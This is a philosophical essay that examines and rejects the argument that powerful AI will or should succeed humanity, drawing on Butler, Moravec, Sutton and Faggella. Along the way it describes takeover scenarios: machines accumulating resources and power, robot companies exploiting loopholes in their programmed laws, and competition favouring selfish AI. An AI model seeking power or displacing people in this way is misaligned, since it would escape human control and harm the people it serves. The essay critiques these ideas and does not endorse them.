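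According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. He would be right if those systems had interests that slavery would harm. But their power doesn't show that they have such interests, since a hydroelectric dam is far more powerful than a mouse, yet people can wrong only the mouse.

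### From Butler to Sutton

The idea that machines will succeed us is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler described a new mechanical kingdom that was developing as the animal kingdom had, with usefulness to people in place of natural selection. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be well treated, because machines would need people to feed, repair and breed them.

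Butler also describes his machines as our future moral superiors because they would be free from jealousy, avarice and shame. This is a strange reason to rank them above us, since a wheelbarrow is also free from jealousy. If self-control is a virtue, it is one because people have passions to control.

Butler did not welcome these successors. He ends the letter by demanding war to the death against every machine, and adds that if this is already impossible, our servitude has begun. Later writers celebrate a similar prediction, so we can't tell from the prediction alone whether to be pleased.

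Samuel Butler may not have meant any of it seriously. He expanded the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines, and some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin. Butler assured Darwin in a letter of 11 May 1872 that he was not, and repeated the denial in the preface to the second edition. In the letter, he called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it for fun, to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by the theologian Joseph Butler.

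Butler wrote a second newspaper article from a different point of view. According to the *Preface to the Revised Edition*, it became the basis for the end of the novel's chapters on machines. There, another Erewhonian writer argues that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has lengthened his arm. If so, a machine is no more our rival than a wooden leg is. This amounts to a collective comparison in which people keep their tools, and it works less well for a machine that can act while its owner is asleep.

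Moravec expected robots to go from the intelligence of insects to that of people by about 2040. He called the eventual result a "worthy successor" to humanity, or humanity without some of its inherited limitations. He argued that people inherit both genes and culture, and that intelligent machines would let culture carry on without biology. Since they would learn our skills and share our goals, he wrote, we could regard them as "the children of our minds". In 1991 he imagined people staying on Earth in a sort of nature reserve while machines spread through space. But in 1995 he told Platt that machines evolving in space would eventually want the planet as well, and that humanity would probably not last long.

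Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called Moravec's book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that Roger Penrose found some of its ideas "horrific". More usefully, Platt himself asked what would stop robot-run companies from exploiting loopholes in the laws programmed into them. Moravec proposed further laws, but admitted that the arrangement was unstable and said that everything would depend on how people created it.

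Moravec denied that the outcome would be a demise, since a new generation of children doesn't mean the extinction of their parents' generation. But parents don't usually die because their children have displaced them, and in his scenario there would be no more human children. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten makes a better case for kinship with machines by asking whether you would care about the future of a child you had built from electronic components. Many people might, if they thought the child could be happy or miserable. But they could care about it as a child without agreeing that it should replace other people's children.

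Sutton's version has four steps, which he gave in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, Sutton calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and says that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He concludes that succession to either AI or AI-augmented people is inevitable.

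The first three steps are plausible if "eventually" can mean centuries, though governments have sometimes restrained a technology without sharing a world view, as when nearly all of them agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step is less secure. People hold far more power than chimpanzees, which supports it, but the cleverest people seldom run countries. Boudry's example of chess programs suggests that, besides ability, a machine would need aims of its own or an owner's instructions before it tried to gain resources.

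Patel accepts all four steps but still rejects Sutton's optimism. Sutton says it is our choice whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements. Patel replies that Nazis were human, and that kinship would not make anyone comfortable handing them power. When Sutton says he is open to change because humanity's record is poor, Patel points out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind this would be. He would treat AIs as parents treat children, trying to give them integrity without planning their careers. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, but agrees that change should be voluntary.

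That last concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If succession will happen whatever people want, it isn't voluntary for those who would refuse it. Moravec had the same difficulty, telling Platt that progress is "inflicted on people" but also that he was only proposing to give people a choice, since customers could decide whether to buy each new household robot. Each purchase might be voluntary, but the buyers would not have agreed to the end of the human race.

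### Evolution has no general direction

The successor argument usually treats evolution as improvement. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wrote that Darwinian evolution "makes progress" by eliminating its mistakes and copying its few successes. Sutton similarly presents designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life.

Most biologists reject the idea of a general law that evolution moves from lower to higher. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring in a particular place, which may be something simpler. Tapeworms, which live in other animals' intestines, have lost the guts their ancestors had, and many cave fish have lost their eyes. Bacteria have flourished for over three billion years and are still far more numerous than animals.

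The most complex organisms alive today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how this could happen without any tendency to improve. Suppose 1,000 lineages all start at the minimum complexity for life. At each step, every lineage is equally likely to gain or lose one unit of complexity, except that none can fall below the minimum. The highest complexity reached keeps rising because the lineages can only spread upward from the minimum. After 100 steps, the most complex lineage will typically be more than 30 units above the minimum, but half of all lineages will still be within about seven units of it.

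Some biologists see more direction in evolution than Gould did. Predators and prey can drive each other to become faster over many generations. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a few major transitions, such as the origins of complex cells and language, but wrote in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do.

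The development of machines does have a direction, because people keep choosing the better ones. By Moravec's figures, the amount of calculation that a given sum of money would buy grew a thousandfold every 20 years for most of the twentieth century, or doubled about every two years. A defender of the successor argument can therefore appeal to engineering instead of biology. But the trend is then in performance by measures that people chose, and it could stop if they chose differently or ran out of ways to improve the machines.

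### Winning does not make the winner better

If machines do come to control most of the world's resources, inferring that they are therefore better would confuse success with merit. Grey squirrels, which people brought to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century, have replaced red squirrels across most of England, partly by carrying a virus that kills red squirrels. Grey squirrels are better at occupying English woods, but nobody concludes that a grey squirrel matters more than a red one.

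In an 1893 lecture, Darwin's defender Thomas Henry Huxley argued that the struggle for existence rewards those fittest for the conditions, who need not be the best people, and that ethical progress depends on resisting this process. Hendrycks goes further, expecting competition to favour selfish AI systems. If he is right, a system's success would be some evidence that it is selfish.

Some advocates of succession don't rely on winning. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of an interview series that includes Sutton, Daniel Faggella asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". The phrase implies that some successors would be unworthy, so somebody has to say what would make one worthy. Intelligence alone seems insufficient. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a future with astonishing technology but no conscious beings, and compared it to a Disneyland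 without children. Such a civilisation could outperform ours at every task without being good for anyone.

A successor with rich experiences and excellent values would be a much stronger candidate, and might be superior in worth on Bentham's view, though not on Kant's. But even this would not make it our *rightful* successor, because mattering more does not by itself entitle it to take our place. Similarly, a happier, kinder and more talented family that would get more out of your house than you do would still need your agreement to buy it.
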